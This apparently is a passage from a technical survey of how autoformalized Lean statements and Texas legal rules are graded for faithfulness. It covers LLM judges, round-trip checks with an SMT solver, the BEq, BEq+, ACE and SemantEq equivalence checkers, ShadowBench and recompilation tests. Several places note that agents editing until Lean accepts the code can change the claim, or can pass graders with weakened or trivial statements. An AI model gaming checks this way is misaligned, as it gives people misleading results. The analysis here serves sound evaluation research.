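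The simplest approach is to ask a language model for a grade. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro grade the Lean code against the source on a scale from 0 to 10. A 10 means the meanings match, and a 9 allows only a tiny mismatch. A 7 or 8 indicates a noticeable difference, such as a claim that is stronger or weaker in an important way. The instructions also forbid defining a difficult concept as a placeholder such as `True`, which type-checking would allow. A candidate counts as faithful if it compiles and both judges give it at least 9.

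### How often compiling statements are faithful

The first version of the study by Zhang and colleagues used 400 textbook entries, and the current version uses 227. In both, the main system was GPT-5.2 run as an agent that could search Mathlib, request a draft from a specialized translator and read Lean's error messages. The table shows its results and the human audits of the judges. The last row comes from a separate random sample of Aristotle's outputs.

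| | 400 entries | 227 statements |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that compiled | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| Outputs that compiled and satisfied both judges | 60.5% | 57.7% |
| Accepted outputs that a human reviewer also accepted | 130 of 133 | 67 of 70 |
| Rejected but compiling outputs that most reviewers also rejected | 95 of 114 | 54 of 67 |
| Agreement between judges and most reviewers, separate sample | 87 of 97 | 54 of 59 |

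Almost 30% of the agent's outputs compiled but did not satisfy the judges, and the reviewers confirmed about four-fifths of those rejections. The gap between the compilation and acceptance rates was smaller for the other systems, and ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points across all eight systems in the current version. On the first version's separate sample, LeanScorer agreed with the reviewers on 75 of 97 outputs, compared with 87 for the two judges.

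Lean's error messages helped the agent write statements that compiled more than they helped it write faithful ones. With no tools, GPT-5.2 produced 54 compiling statements out of 227, and the judges accepted 45 of them. With error messages alone, it produced 203 compiling statements, and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but failed the judges rose from 9 to 76. Among agents with access to error messages, the judges accepted 83% of the outputs from runs of one or two steps and 11% of those from runs of 19 to 24 steps. Hard statements probably take longer anyway, so the length of a run may not be what causes the errors. But an agent that keeps editing until Lean accepts the code can get there by changing the claim.

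### What judges miss

The human reviewers also make mistakes. Of the 67 rejected outputs in the current version, one reviewer considered 22 faithful, while another graded 62 and considered only 8 faithful. Checks in Lean later showed that at least three outputs accepted by a majority of the reviewers were unfaithful. One of these used `HasSum`, Mathlib's standard notion of an infinite sum, which for real numbers requires absolute convergence. The source did not assume absolute convergence, but both judges and two of the three reviewers accepted the output.

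Mei and Douglas compared judges on three sets of statements with known labels. Between 4% and 16% of the statements that GPT-5.5 accepted were wrong, depending on the set. For LeanScorer, with GPT-5.5 as its underlying model, the range was 4% to 13%. But LeanScorer rejected 28% to 54% of the correct statements, compared with 8% to 18% for GPT-5.5 alone. When GPT-5.5 graded 16 statements at once instead of one at a time, it accepted more wrong ones on every set.

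One wrong statement passed every judge that Mei and Douglas tried. The source lists the zeros of a certain function in one quarter of the complex plane, in order of increasing absolute value. The Lean version instead assumes that their real parts increase. No list can satisfy this, because the function has zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so no zero can come first. The hypotheses are therefore contradictory, and the theorem is vacuously true. Mei and Douglas found the fault with a mechanical test that replaces the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless symbol and reruns the finished proof. If Lean still accepts the proof, the proof never used the conclusion, usually because the hypotheses contradict each other.

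A judge can also correctly accept a translation as faithful when the original statement is false. One textbook-style claim in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark bounds |1 − (f(0) + f′(0)z + ...)/f(0)| by a constant times |z|ᵐ⁺¹, where the sum stops at the m-th power of z. For f(z) = eᶻ and m = 1, the left side is |z|, and no constant C makes |z| ≤ C|z|² for all small z. The Lean version reproduces the claim exactly, so the judges accepted it. Mei and Douglas detected the problem by evaluating both sides at sample points. A translation benchmark should still accept this candidate, though a library of theorems should reject it.

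Taking more votes from the same judge is a common precaution. *Sage* (2026) counts a candidate as a success only if it compiles and one judge model accepts it four times out of four. This reduces random errors, but it cannot remove a mistake that the judge makes consistently. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 regrade, five times each, the outputs it had rejected from the two newest systems. It kept rejecting 37 of the 50 that a closer review had cleared of translation errors, and by majority vote it accepted 2 of the 4 that did contain one. They also gave the judge the relevant Mathlib definitions for 16 outputs that it had rejected and humans considered faithful. It accepted the same 8 with and without the definitions.

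Despite these limits, language models find errors that careful people overlook. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people formalized and reviewed 50 statements by hand. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then audited the work and found mistakes in 11 formalizations, and missing assumptions in the papers behind 7 others. Language model judges are well suited to this use because a person examines each objection, though many objections can be false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for six types of error in 92 problems, it caught 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its objections were correct.

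### Translating back and formalizing again

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, compare two formal versions with each other, so the verdict comes from a logic program instead of a language model's opinion. Their sources are 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. The method has four steps:

1. A language model formalizes the rule.
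2. In a separate call, without access to the original rule, the language model translates the formula back into English.
3. In another separate call, it formalizes that English text.
4. A program called an SMT solver looks for a situation in which the two formulas give different answers. If none exists, they are logically equivalent and the rule passes.

When a rule fails, a language model examines all four texts and identifies the first step that lost some of the meaning. Another call repairs that step, the later steps run again, and the solver repeats its comparison. The process stops after three rounds.

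Before repair, between 45% and 67% of the rules passed, depending on the type of law and on whether Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 translated them. With repair, 79% to 86% passed. GPT-5.2 was poor at finding the faulty step and nearly always picked the first one. When Claude diagnosed the faults and GPT-5.2 did everything else, 91% of the traffic rules and 95% of the wildlife rules passed.

To test whether passing was related to faithfulness, Amrollahi and colleagues used a smaller language model to compare each original rule with its English back-translation. Rules that still failed after repair were 1.45 to 2.52 times as likely as passing rules to have a back-translation that the smaller model classified as unrelated or contradictory. One author also judged 25 formalizations without seeing the solver's results. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed.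 The other four had minor errors.

The sample is small, but it suggests that a failure is weak evidence against the first formalization, because the meaning is often lost in a later step. For the traffic rules, Claude attributed the failure to the first formalization in 25% of cases and to the second in 55%. A benchmark that scored systems by pass rate would therefore penalize some faithful formalizations for errors in the steps meant to test them.

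A wrong formalization can also pass the check. Suppose the rule is that drivers must stop for a school bus unless it is on the other side of a divided highway. If the first formalization omits the exception, the back-translation will probably be "drivers must stop for a school bus". The second formalization then omits the exception too, and the solver correctly reports that the two formulas are equivalent. An error in the first step usually carries through because the later steps have no access to the original rule. Repair does not help because it starts only when the formulas differ.

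Comparing the back-translation with the source would expose the missing exception. Mei and Douglas do this for theorems. One language model translates the Lean statement, stripped of comments, into English, and another compares the English with the source. But this comparison again depends on a judge, and the judge accepted the statement about zeros with the wrong ordering.

The solver-based method is harder to apply to theorems. The solver settled every comparison of Texas rules in under a second, but no program can decide in general whether two Lean statements are equivalent. *ITPEval* (2026) runs round trips on theorems and checks only whether the formal text is valid after the first and last steps. In Lean, about 11% of the outputs from five language models were valid at each of these steps. Two valid statements can mean quite different things, so this test detects much less than the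 solver does.

### Choosing among faithful statements

Type-checking gives the same result for every well-formed version. The Lean versions of the 1987 Olympiad problem all pass, and so do *ProofNet*'s two definitions of a perfect set, although only one gives direct access to Mathlib's theorems on the subject.

Ease of proof is part of fruitfulness, so provability looks more promising, but a statement may be easy to prove because the translator chose it well, or because the translator weakened it or did part of the work in advance. One miniF2F problem defines an operation a * b = aᵇ + bᵃ and asks for a proof that 2 * 6 = 100. A released Lean version leaves out the operation and states that 2⁶ + 6² = 100, which is the easiest version to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues classify it as an incorrect translation.

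A perfect judge following Zhang and colleagues' instructions would give every faithful version a 10, but GPT-5.2 was less consistent. Of the 50 rejected outputs without translation errors, the closer review attributed 20 rejections to the judge penalizing an equivalent but non-standard way of writing the statement. In 10 other cases, the judge had accepted an essentially identical statement from the other system. Lean proved the two statements equivalent in 9 of the 10. One pair matched character for character and received grades of 10 and 2.

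People can disagree about such choices too. One exercise is to prove that the map sending x to (x, 1) is an injective group homomorphism. Aristotle used Mathlib's ready-made version of this map, which already includes the proof that it is a homomorphism, and stated only that it is injective. This is a natural choice for a Mathlib user. Both language-model judges gave this formalization 10, but two of the three human reviewers gave it 6 and 7.

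Grades therefore vary among faithful statements, partly at random and partly in favor of familiar forms. Familiar forms may well be more useful on average, because Mathlib's theorems are written for them. None of these studies tested whether they are, and a judge that prefers familiar forms could reject an unfamiliar version that would make later proofs much shorter. *Sage* also has a judge compare candidates in pairs, but the criterion is which one better captures the meaning.

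The round trip accepts any two equivalent formulas, however different they look. In the Texas study, though, Amrollahi and colleagues chose much of the representation before the test. They included in every prompt a fixed vocabulary of close to 200 predicates, which are basic properties and relations such as "this vehicle is on this roadway at this time". They drafted the vocabulary by hand, extended it with a language model, and edited it so that many rules could share the same predicates. No score measures how good these choices were, but the failures give some indication. Every repair method failed on 26 rules, and one recurring reason was that the vocabulary lacked a predicate the rule needed, so the two formalizations used different substitutes.

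## Proving a formal statement equivalent to a reference

If a benchmark includes a trusted Lean version of each statement, a grader can use Lean to check a proof that the candidate and the reference imply each other. This check does not depend on a language model's judgment, and it can succeed even when the two statements look quite different. The hard part is deciding which proofs should count, because some valid proofs connect unrelated statements.

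### How BEq and BEq+ work

Lean has a built-in notion of sameness called definitional equality, which holds when Lean can turn one expression into the other by computing and unfolding definitions. It covers renamed variables, and it makes n + 0 the same as n for a natural number n. It does not make 0 + n the same as n, because Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so proving that they are equal requires induction. *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested definitional equality on 200 pairs of statements. Experts considered 70 of the pairs equivalent, but only 8 of those were definitionally equal.

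Their own method, BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence), also allows short proofs. One of their examples is the theorem that a finite group with an even number of elements has an element, other than the identity, that is its own inverse. Suppose the reference writes the hypothesis as `Even (card G)` and the candidate writes it as `card G % 2 = 0`. BEq derives the candidate from the reference as follows:

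1. It gives Lean the reference as a theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof, so that Lean treats it as true.
2. It runs `exact?`, a command that searches the library and the hypotheses for something that proves the goal.
3. If that fails, a language model writes several proofs (16 in the test), using only eleven permitted tactics, which are Lean's proof commands.
4. The direction succeeds if Lean accepts at least one proof that uses the reference.

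In this example, two lines are enough:

```lean
have hG : Even (card G) := by exact?
exact reference hG
```

The first line converts the candidate's hypothesis into the reference's, and the second applies the reference. BEq then swaps the two statements and tries again, counting them as equivalent only if both directions succeed. Liu and colleagues deliberately restrict the prover to eleven tactics. They argue that people regard statements as equivalent when a brief argument connects them, so a weak prover is part of their definition of equivalence.

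Poiroux and colleagues replaced the language model with a fixed list of proof strategies that runs on an ordinary processor. Their method, BEq+, tries to prove each statement from the other. It first tries `exact?` and accepts the result only if it uses the other statement. It next tries to match the goal's conclusion with the other statement's conclusion, and uses standard tactics to prove any remaining hypotheses and differences. Finally, it tries to prove the other statement's conclusion as an intermediate fact and derive the goal from it. If every strategy fails in either direction, BEq+ by convention reports that the statements are not equivalent, although a failed search does not prove that they differ.

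### Agreement with human labels

To test such methods, Poiroux and colleagues turned their hand-graded results into a dataset called ProofNetVerif. Each of its 3,752 entries contains an informal exercise from *ProofNet*, a reference, a candidate written by a language model, and a human label for whether the candidate is equivalent to the informal exercise. The labels mark 1,142 candidates as equivalent.

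On this dataset, BEq+ accepted about 550 correct candidates and 11 incorrect ones, so 98.0% of its acceptances were correct, but it accepted only 48.3% of the correct candidates. The `exact?` step alone accepted 30.9% of the correct candidates and no incorrect ones. BEq+ missed more correct candidates when statements were long, accepting 62.5% of them when the reference had fewer than 115 characters and 29.6% when it had more than 165.

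BEq did better on its own 200 pairs, where it accepted 51 of the 70 equivalent pairs and none of the other 130. A language-model judge, DeepSeek-V2.5 with majority voting, accepted 60 of the 70 but also 25 pairs that were not equivalent. BEq's figures can't be compared with those for BEq+ because these 200 pairs were easier. The `exact?` step alone found 67% of the equivalent pairs among them.

Because BEq+ misses so many correct candidates, it understates a system's accuracy. With the best method Poiroux and colleagues tried, GPT-4o correctly formalized 45.1% of the *ProofNet* test exercises according to human graders, but only 23.4% according to BEq+. BEq+ is much better at ranking systems. Across 65 combinations of language model and prompting method, its scores correlated at 0.974 with human-graded accuracy, compared with 0.655 for the rate of type-checking.

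Such a ranking is reliable only if BEq+ misses a similar share of every system's correct answers. A system whose correct statements differ more from the references would lose more credit, even if its choices were good.

### Any two proved theorems are equivalent

In logic, two statements are equivalent whenever both are true, whatever they are about. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Equivalence for Evaluating Autoformalized Statements*, make this the main objection to grading by logical equivalence. Since Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, Lean can verify that the theorem is equivalent to 1 + 1 = 2:

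```lean
example : (1 + 1 = 2) ↔ FermatLastTheorem :=
  ⟨fun _ => flt, fun _ => rfl⟩
```

Here `flt` stands for the finished proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and `rfl` proves 1 + 1 = 2 by computation. Each `fun _` takes the assumed statement and ignores it. The proof is valid, but nobody would accept 1 + 1 = 2 as a translation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The references in a benchmark of theorems are supposed to be true. A perfect prover could therefore prove each of them equivalent to every true candidate, and the comparison would test only whether the candidate is true. The earlier examples of weakened statements showed that this is a poor test of faithfulness.

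BEq and BEq+ avoid most of these matches because their provers are weak and they check for uses of the other statement, but they still accept some. Poiroux and colleagues give an example about Gaussian integers, which are the numbers x + yi with x and y integers. The reference states that if an integer a divides an integer b among the Gaussian integers, then a divides b among the ordinary integers. The candidate both assumes and concludes that a divides b among the ordinary integers, so it has no content. BEq+ accepted the pair because Lean's simplifier can easily prove either statement.

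BEq+ wrongly accepts more non-equivalent pairs when it uses a stronger prover. Yu and colleagues ran it on the 2,236 pairs in ProofNetVerif that compile but are labeled non-equivalent. The standard version accepted 2 of them. With Aesop, an automatic prover for Lean, it accepted 4, and with the language model GPT-5.6 Luna it accepted 16.

Sixteen errors are only 0.7% of the 2,236 pairs. The language model also raised the share of equivalent pairs that BEq+ accepted from 60.7% to 68.9%, so some users might reasonably prefer the stronger version. But a grader should not become less trustworthy as provers improve, and the problem can be much worse on harder cases.

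In *SemantEq*, Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove both directions of the equivalence for 104 pairs that their review had reclassified as non-equivalent. The model succeeded on 45 pairs when the prompt asked for any proof that compiled, and on 43 when it asked for the shortest proof. Most of these candidates were close to their references, since the original graders had accepted them.

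### Comparing premises with premises

Yu and colleagues propose a stricter relation called structure-aware equivalence. It begins by writing each statement as a list of variables, a list of premises H₁ to Hₘ, and a conclusion C. It then looks for a one-to-one matching between the variables of the two statements. Matched variables must have compatible types and the same quantifier ("for all" or "there exists"), and the matching must preserve the order of quantifiers where that order matters. Under a single matching, Lean has to prove two equivalences:

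```
premises:     (H₁ and ... and Hₘ)  ↔  (H₁′ and ... and Hₙ′)
conclusions:  C  ↔  C′
```

Both must hold for all values of the variables, without assuming the premises. Take these two statements about natural numbers:

```
for all x, y:   if x > 0, then x + y > 0
for all a, b:   if b > 0, then a + b > 0
```

Matching x with a fails because the premise x > 0 becomes a > 0, which is not equivalent to b > 0. Matching x with b and y with a works. The premises become identical, and the conclusions b + a > 0 and a + b > 0 are equivalent because the order of addition does not matter.

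The relation is stricter than logical equivalence, even for statements about the same objects. "P implies Q" and "P implies (P and Q)" are logically equivalent, since both already assume P. Let P be "n is a prime greater than 2" and let Q be "n is odd". The premises match, but the conclusions are "n is odd" and "n is an odd prime greater than 2". The relation compares these conclusions without assuming the premise, and for n = 9 the first is true and the second is false, so the statements do not match.

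The same rule separates "P implies Q" from "not Q implies not P", although mathematicians switch between these two forms all the time.

Statements without premises need a different rule, because comparing the truth of two conclusions would again match any two theorems. Two equations or inequalities match if they have the same relation and the expressions on each side are equal, though either statement may be written in reverse. For example, a < b matches b > a, but not a + 1 < b + 1. A statement with premises never matches one without. Fermat's Last Theorem, written out, has variables with no counterpart in 1 + 1 = 2, so that pair fails immediately.

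ACE, the program that applies these rules, returns one of three verdicts. It reports equivalence if Lean proves the required facts under some matching, and non-equivalence if the structures cannot match or Lean refutes every possible matching. Otherwise it reports an inconclusive result. A better prover can settle more inconclusive cases, but it cannot change which pairs count as equivalent.

### How the stricter checker performs

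Yu and colleagues built two sets of 50 pairs to expose weaknesses in existing methods. The first set pairs unrelated statements that Lean can prove equivalent, such as n · 1 = n for natural numbers and s = s for strings. BEq+ accepted 94–96% of these pairs, depending on its prover, and ACE accepted none. LeanScorer, which grades a candidate component by component against the informal source, accepted 4%.

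Each statement in the second set is a reference with one small change of meaning. In one, a theorem about all groups becomes a theorem about commutative groups. LeanScorer accepted 42% of these statements. ACE again accepted none, rejecting 74% and returning an inconclusive verdict for the rest.

These percentages show which errors each method can make, but not how often it makes them. The first set contains only pairs that Lean had already proved equivalent, so BEq+ was almost certain to accept a high proportion of them. ProofNetVerif is a better guide to ordinary performance, though its labels also needed attention.

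Of the pairs labeled equivalent, 1,127 still compiled. Yu and colleagues reviewed them by asking whether one informal sentence could faithfully describe both formal statements. GPT-6 Astra proposed the classifications and people checked them. They agreed with 787 labels and disputed 340. The disputed pairs differ in these ways:

- 134 change the conclusion or a property in it.
- 111 change the domain or the type of structure, for example from any field to the real numbers.
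- 52 change the assumptions.
- 26 change the quantifiers.
- 17 change the logical form.

The original graders compared each candidate with the informal exercise rather than the reference, and the two may differ, so many of the disputed labels are not mistakes. In one disputed pair, both statements formalize the fact that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd n, but the reference covers natural numbers and the candidate covers all integers. If the exercise specifies only "odd n", both are reasonable readings.

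The table gives the share of each group that each method accepted as equivalent.

| Method | 787 agreed pairs | 340 disputed pairs | 2,236 non-equivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEq+, standard version | 60.7% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| BEq+ with GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.9% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| ACE with GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.6% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| LeanScorer with GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.4% | 43.8% | 5.1% |

ACE accepted slightly fewer of the agreed pairs than the standard BEq+. It rejected about 32% of them and left about 10–12% undecided, depending on the prover. Better provers can help decide the remaining pairs, but most of the rejections follow from the relation itself.

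In one rejected pair, the reference assumes that x is nilpotent, and the candidate assumes that some power of x is zero, which is Mathlib's definition of nilpotent. Unfolding the definition introduces a variable for the power that has no counterpart in the reference, so ACE reports non-equivalence. Lean would treat the two hypotheses as definitionally equal. ACE also rejected a pair in which the reference assumes that each set in a sequence is "open and dense" and the candidate splits this into two hypotheses. The candidate also expresses the existence of a common point, as stated in the reference, as a nonempty intersection.

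Even a certified rejection therefore means only that a candidate's structure differs from the reference's. It does not mean that the candidate is unfaithful.

### Restricting the steps of the proof

Li and colleagues take a different approach. Their relation, also called SemantEq, does not require premises to match premises. It requires a chain of permitted steps that turns one statement into the other. There are four kinds of step:

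- **Logical rearrangement**, such as reordering hypotheses or replacing an implication with its contrapositive.
- **Rewriting** with an equation or an "if and only if" theorem that the library already contains.
- **Changing variables**, by adding an unused variable or replacing a general one with a specific expression.
- **Weakening**, such as dropping part of a conclusion or adding a hypothesis.

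The last two kinds can lose information, so SemantEq requires one chain from the reference to the candidate and another chain back.

One example is an Olympiad problem about the average of 90 numbers, each involving a sine. The reference adds the numbers and multiplies the sum by 1/90. The candidate divides each number by 90 before adding. Two library equations connect them: (1/a) · b = b/a, and the rule that dividing a sum is the same as dividing each of its terms. The proof of equivalence leaves the trigonometry unchanged and doesn't require solving the problem.

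This relation covers more reformulations than structure-aware equivalence does. It relates a statement to its contrapositive, and it relates a < b to a + 1 < b + 1 because Mathlib contains a theorem connecting them. It can also relate a statement about natural numbers to one about non-negative integers.

However, the definition depends on the library and is still too loose on its own. If Mathlib contains a theorem of the form "A if and only if B", the rewriting rule can use it to replace B with A, which turns the theorem into "A if and only if A". The rule also works in reverse, so the definition counts a substantive theorem as equivalent to a trivial one.

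Li and colleagues therefore also audit each proof. They examine the proof term, the complete proof object that Lean checks, to see whether the proof relies on the assumed statement. One audit removes that statement and repeats the proof. If the goal can still be proved, the audit rejects the proof, which rules out "A if and only if A". Another audit rejects a candidate that adds an unrelated truth, such as "√2 is irrational and 2 + 2 = 4".

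The search program that uses these rules accepted 242 equivalent pairs from the ProofNetVerif test set and no non-equivalent ones. BEq+ accepted 230 equivalent pairs and 8 non-equivalent ones, according to the published labels. Giving the search about nine times as much computing time added at most three pairs, because the pairs it missed usually required a kind of step that the program was not designed to perform.

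Li and colleagues then let GPT-5.6 Sol write the proofs and applied a version of the audits to them. This raised the number of equivalent pairs accepted from 266 to 330, out of 407. None of the 104 reclassified pairs passed the audits, including those for which the model had written compiling proofs in both directions.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the audits could not have accepted 88 of the 104 pairs. Li and colleagues reviewed those 88 because their programs had failed to certify both directions. The search program accepted none of the 832 test pairs already labeled non-equivalent, which is stronger evidence, though Li and colleagues found one wrong acceptance in the part of the dataset they did not score. Separating the writing of proofs from the judging of them is still an advantage, because a stronger prover can find more equivalences without loosening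 the standard.

### Scoring partial similarity

A proof-based check gives no partial credit, so a candidate with one wrong symbol gets the same result as one on the wrong subject. *ASSESS* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded score instead. It represents each formal statement as a tree of operations. In the tree for x + y > 0, ">" is at the top, "+" and 0 are below it, and x and y are below the "+". A related method, *GTED* (2025), measures how many changes it takes to turn one tree into the other and gives less weight to harmless changes, such as renaming a variable.

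*GTED* judged 70.7% of pairs from miniF2F and 69.9% of pairs from ProofNet correctly. Its agreement with the human labels was 0.438 on miniF2F and 0.402 on ProofNet, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *ASSESS* (2025) includes a larger test set of 1,247 expert-labeled pairs of statements.

A graded score is useful for tracking progress, but how much the tree changes is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. For natural numbers, "if x > 0, then x + y > 0" is true. Changing the first ">" to "≥" alters one symbol and makes the statement false, because x and y could both be zero. Taking the contrapositive rearranges the whole tree but gives an equivalent statement.

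### When the candidate is better than the reference

All these methods treat the reference as the standard, so their results depend on its quality and on its writer's choices. A candidate that repeats a mistake in the reference passes, and one that corrects the mistake may fail.

One of the disputed pairs, for example, formalizes the standard exercise of proving that a ring R is commutative if x³ = x for every x in R. The candidate's conclusion is the intended one, that ab = ba for all a and b in R. The reference's conclusion is only that some commutative ring structure exists on the set R, and that structure need not be related to the multiplication R already has. Every nonempty set has such a structure, so the reference is true even without the assumption that x³ = x. The review by Yu and colleagues correctly counted the candidate as a departure from the reference, but the candidate is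 the better formalization.

A candidate can also fail because it is more informative than the reference. In another exercise, the reference states that the center of a product of two groups is isomorphic to the product of their centers. The center of a group consists of the elements that commute with everything in it. Some candidates state that the two are equal as sets. The equality identifies which elements are in the center, which later proofs usually need, while an isomorphism means only that the two groups have the same structure. Li and colleagues reclassified four such candidates as non-equivalent.

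Sometimes the reference is more general than the source. An exercise in Walter Rudin's analysis textbook says that a lower bound of a nonempty set is at most any upper bound. Rudin's ordered sets are total, meaning that any two elements are comparable, but the reference also covers partial orders. Because of this difference, four candidates that stayed closer to Rudin lost their "equivalent" label. A user of the library might well prefer the general version, but a translator who followed the book did not make an error.

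Even the location of a condition can decide whether a candidate statement passes the audit. A 1983 Olympiad problem asks for all functions on the positive real numbers with certain properties. The reference uses a type that contains only positive numbers, while one candidate uses all real numbers and lists positivity among the properties that characterize a solution. A hand-written Lean proof shows that the two statements are logically equivalent, but the SemantEq audit rejected every proof connecting them. When Li and colleagues moved positivity into a hypothesis, the audit accepted proofs in both directions. The result depended on how the reference was written, not on which representation is easier to work with.

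A looser relation would accept more of these candidates but would not record the differences. Under SemantEq's definition, for example, a theorem about natural numbers would get full marks whether it used `Irreducible` or `Prime`, because a Mathlib theorem connects the two.

An equivalence relation cannot show that a candidate statement is better than the reference, however strict or loose it is, because equivalence is symmetric. A strict relation penalizes improvements along with errors, and loosening it can remove that penalty but still gives no credit for the improvements.

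The separate directions contain some of the missing information. With the prompt that worked best on equivalent pairs, the SemantEq audit accepted exactly one direction for 67 of the 104 reclassified pairs. For each of these, the accepted direction shows which statement is at least as strong. A benchmark could report whether a candidate implies its reference, which would distinguish a generalization from a mistake that weakens the claim. But strength is only a rough guide to fruitfulness, since the strongest version of a theorem is not always the easiest to apply.

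## Testing a formal statement by what follows from it

A grader can check whether particular facts follow from a candidate formalization instead of comparing it with a complete reference. This is similar to testing a program on inputs whose correct outputs are known. If a consequence of the source theorem does not follow from the candidate, the two differ in meaning.

### How ShadowBench works

*SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) fixes a set of consequences, called shadows, for each intended theorem, chosen so that together they imply the theorem. A candidate formal statement passes if it compiles, implies every shadow (the forward checks) and follows from all the shadows combined (the backward check).

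If the intended theorem has the form "A implies B₁ and B₂", its shadows are "A implies B₁" and "A implies B₂". For example, for a whole number n, A could be "n is a multiple of 12", B₁ "n is even" and B₂ "n is a multiple of 3".

| Candidate's conclusion, if n is a multiple of 12 | Implies both shadows | Follows from the shadows |
|---|---|---|
| n is even and a multiple of 3 (faithful) | yes | yes |
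| n is even (too weak) | no | yes |
| n is even, a multiple of 3 and a multiple of 4 (too strong) | yes | no |

The weak candidate does not imply that the number is a multiple of 3. The strong one does not follow from the shadows, because 6 is even and a multiple of 3 but not a multiple of 4. A second score gives partial credit, with half the marks for the share of forward checks passed and half for passing the backward check. The weak candidate would get 0.75 and the strong one 0.5.

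Faults in real candidates are harder to see. One problem concerns Brahmagupta's formula, which gives the area of a four-sided figure inscribed in a circle from its side lengths. A system assumed that a number K equals a certain sum of sines and proved the formula for K. The proof is correct, but the area never appears in the statement, and the candidate failed in both directions.

### Results and agreement with experts

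ShadowBench has 178 problems in eight areas of mathematics, 13 at research level and the rest at postgraduate level. A system receives an informal theorem with its proof and has to write both in Lean. A language model, Qwen3-235B, drafted the shadows from reference formalizations, and Lean checked that each set was complete. The first draft was complete for 85% of the problems, and experts guided the repair of the others. The work took about ten minutes per problem, and the same checks can grade any number of candidates.

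The best system was Claude Code running Opus 4.8 with a set of Lean tools called Numina-Lean-Agent. Its output compiled for 61.8% of the problems but passed the checks in both directions for only 11.2%. Of the 110 outputs that compiled, 20 passed in both directions, 20 passed only the backward check, 5 passed only the forward checks, and 65 passed neither. Without the extra tools, the output compiled for 20.2% of the problems and passed for 2.8%, so the tools raised the compile rate by 41.6 percentage points but the pass rate by only 8.4.

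Two experts judged the 242 compiling outputs of six other configurations and accepted 43. The shadow checks accepted 40 of those 43 and none of the other 199, so they matched the experts on 98.8% of the outputs. The three misses were correct theorems whose supporting definitions or lemmas did not have the expected names. BEq+, which tries to prove a candidate equivalent to the reference, matched the experts on 80.6% of the outputs. Compilation matched them on only the 17.8% that they accepted, since all 242 outputs compiled.

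Every output in the sample compiled, so the 17.8% figure is just the share of outputs that the experts accepted. A grader that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts 82.2% of the time, slightly more often than BEq+ did. BEq+ accepted only 8 of the 43 faithful outputs and also accepted 12 unfaithful ones.

Han and colleagues attribute those wrong acceptances to BEq+ comparing only the final theorems and ignoring the definitions that a candidate supplies. In one problem about projective morphisms, a kind of map in algebraic geometry, two language models defined "projective" as "proper", a weaker property, so their proofs that projective morphisms are proper were trivial. A shadow that requires an embedding into projective space reveals the error.

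The method has less to check when a theorem has a single conclusion. Most *ProofNet* exercises are like this and need only one or two short checks. Across 16 language models, pass rates on *ProofNet* were on average only 2.1 percentage points below compilation rates. The checks still matched every expert label on a sample of one small language model's output.

### Why the checking proofs have to be fixed

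Han and colleagues describe a pass as a certificate that the candidate and the intended theorem are logically equivalent, but equivalence alone would add no information. A compiling candidate comes with a proof, and any two proved theorems are logically equivalent, even 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean could even derive the strong candidate in the table from the shadows without using them, since every multiple of 12 is a multiple of 4.

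The test can discriminate only because the checking proofs exist before the candidate does. The instructions for drafting them require each forward proof to use the candidate by name and each backward proof to use only the shadows. For the example, the forward checks would look like this:

```lean
example (n : ℕ) (h : 12 ∣ n) : 2 ∣ n := by exact (main n h).1
example (n : ℕ) (h : 12 ∣ n) : 3 ∣ n := by exact (main n h).2
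```

Here `main` is the candidate, and `.1` and `.2` extract the two parts of its conclusion. If `main` states only that 1 + 1 = 2, it has no such parts and both checks fail. A single `exact` line like these is enough for 77.1% of the checks in ShadowBench. A pass therefore means that the shadows follow from the candidate by specific, mostly very short proofs, which is much more informative than logical equivalence.

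Fixed proofs also break easily. A candidate that concludes `3 ∣ n ∧ 2 ∣ n` is just as faithful, but `.1` extracts the wrong part. The checks include alternatives for common variations in notation. If those and some automatic renaming fail, Qwen3-235B may write an adapter, a proof that the candidate's declaration is equivalent to the reference's. The original objection then applies again, because a good enough prover can write an adapter between any two theorems.

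Some of the printed checks have gaps too. One shadow in an algebraic geometry example follows from a Mathlib theorem, and its check never uses the candidate's theorem. The backward check that Han and colleagues print in full derives the reference's conclusion from the shadows. The candidate does not appear in it, so a check in that form could not detect a conclusion added to the candidate. The evaluator must be applying some backward checks differently, since 70 of the best system's 110 compiling outputs failed them.

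The objection therefore still applies to ShadowBench in principle, but the expert comparison found no wrong acceptances, which suggests that the gaps did little harm with the current adapter. A stronger language model in that role could accept more unrelated theorems, as BEq+ did with a stronger prover. One remedy would be to audit each adapter as Li and colleagues audit their equivalence proofs.

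### Recompiling later theorems

Lean projects already contain consequences of their theorems. Kim, Han and Hwang (2026), in *Benchmarking Testing in Automated Theorem Proving*, replace the original declaration with a candidate and recompile everything in the project that depends on it. The candidate passes only if all later theorems still compile, and Testing Accuracy is the share of candidates that pass. The benchmark has 2,206 problems from five projects, with an average of 41 later theorems each.

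Suppose a system is asked to state and prove that a + b = b + a, but proves a + b = a + b instead. The file compiles, but a later theorem that needs it to swap the two terms does not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest Testing Accuracy of 18 language models, at 38.9%, although 80.3% of its candidates compiled.

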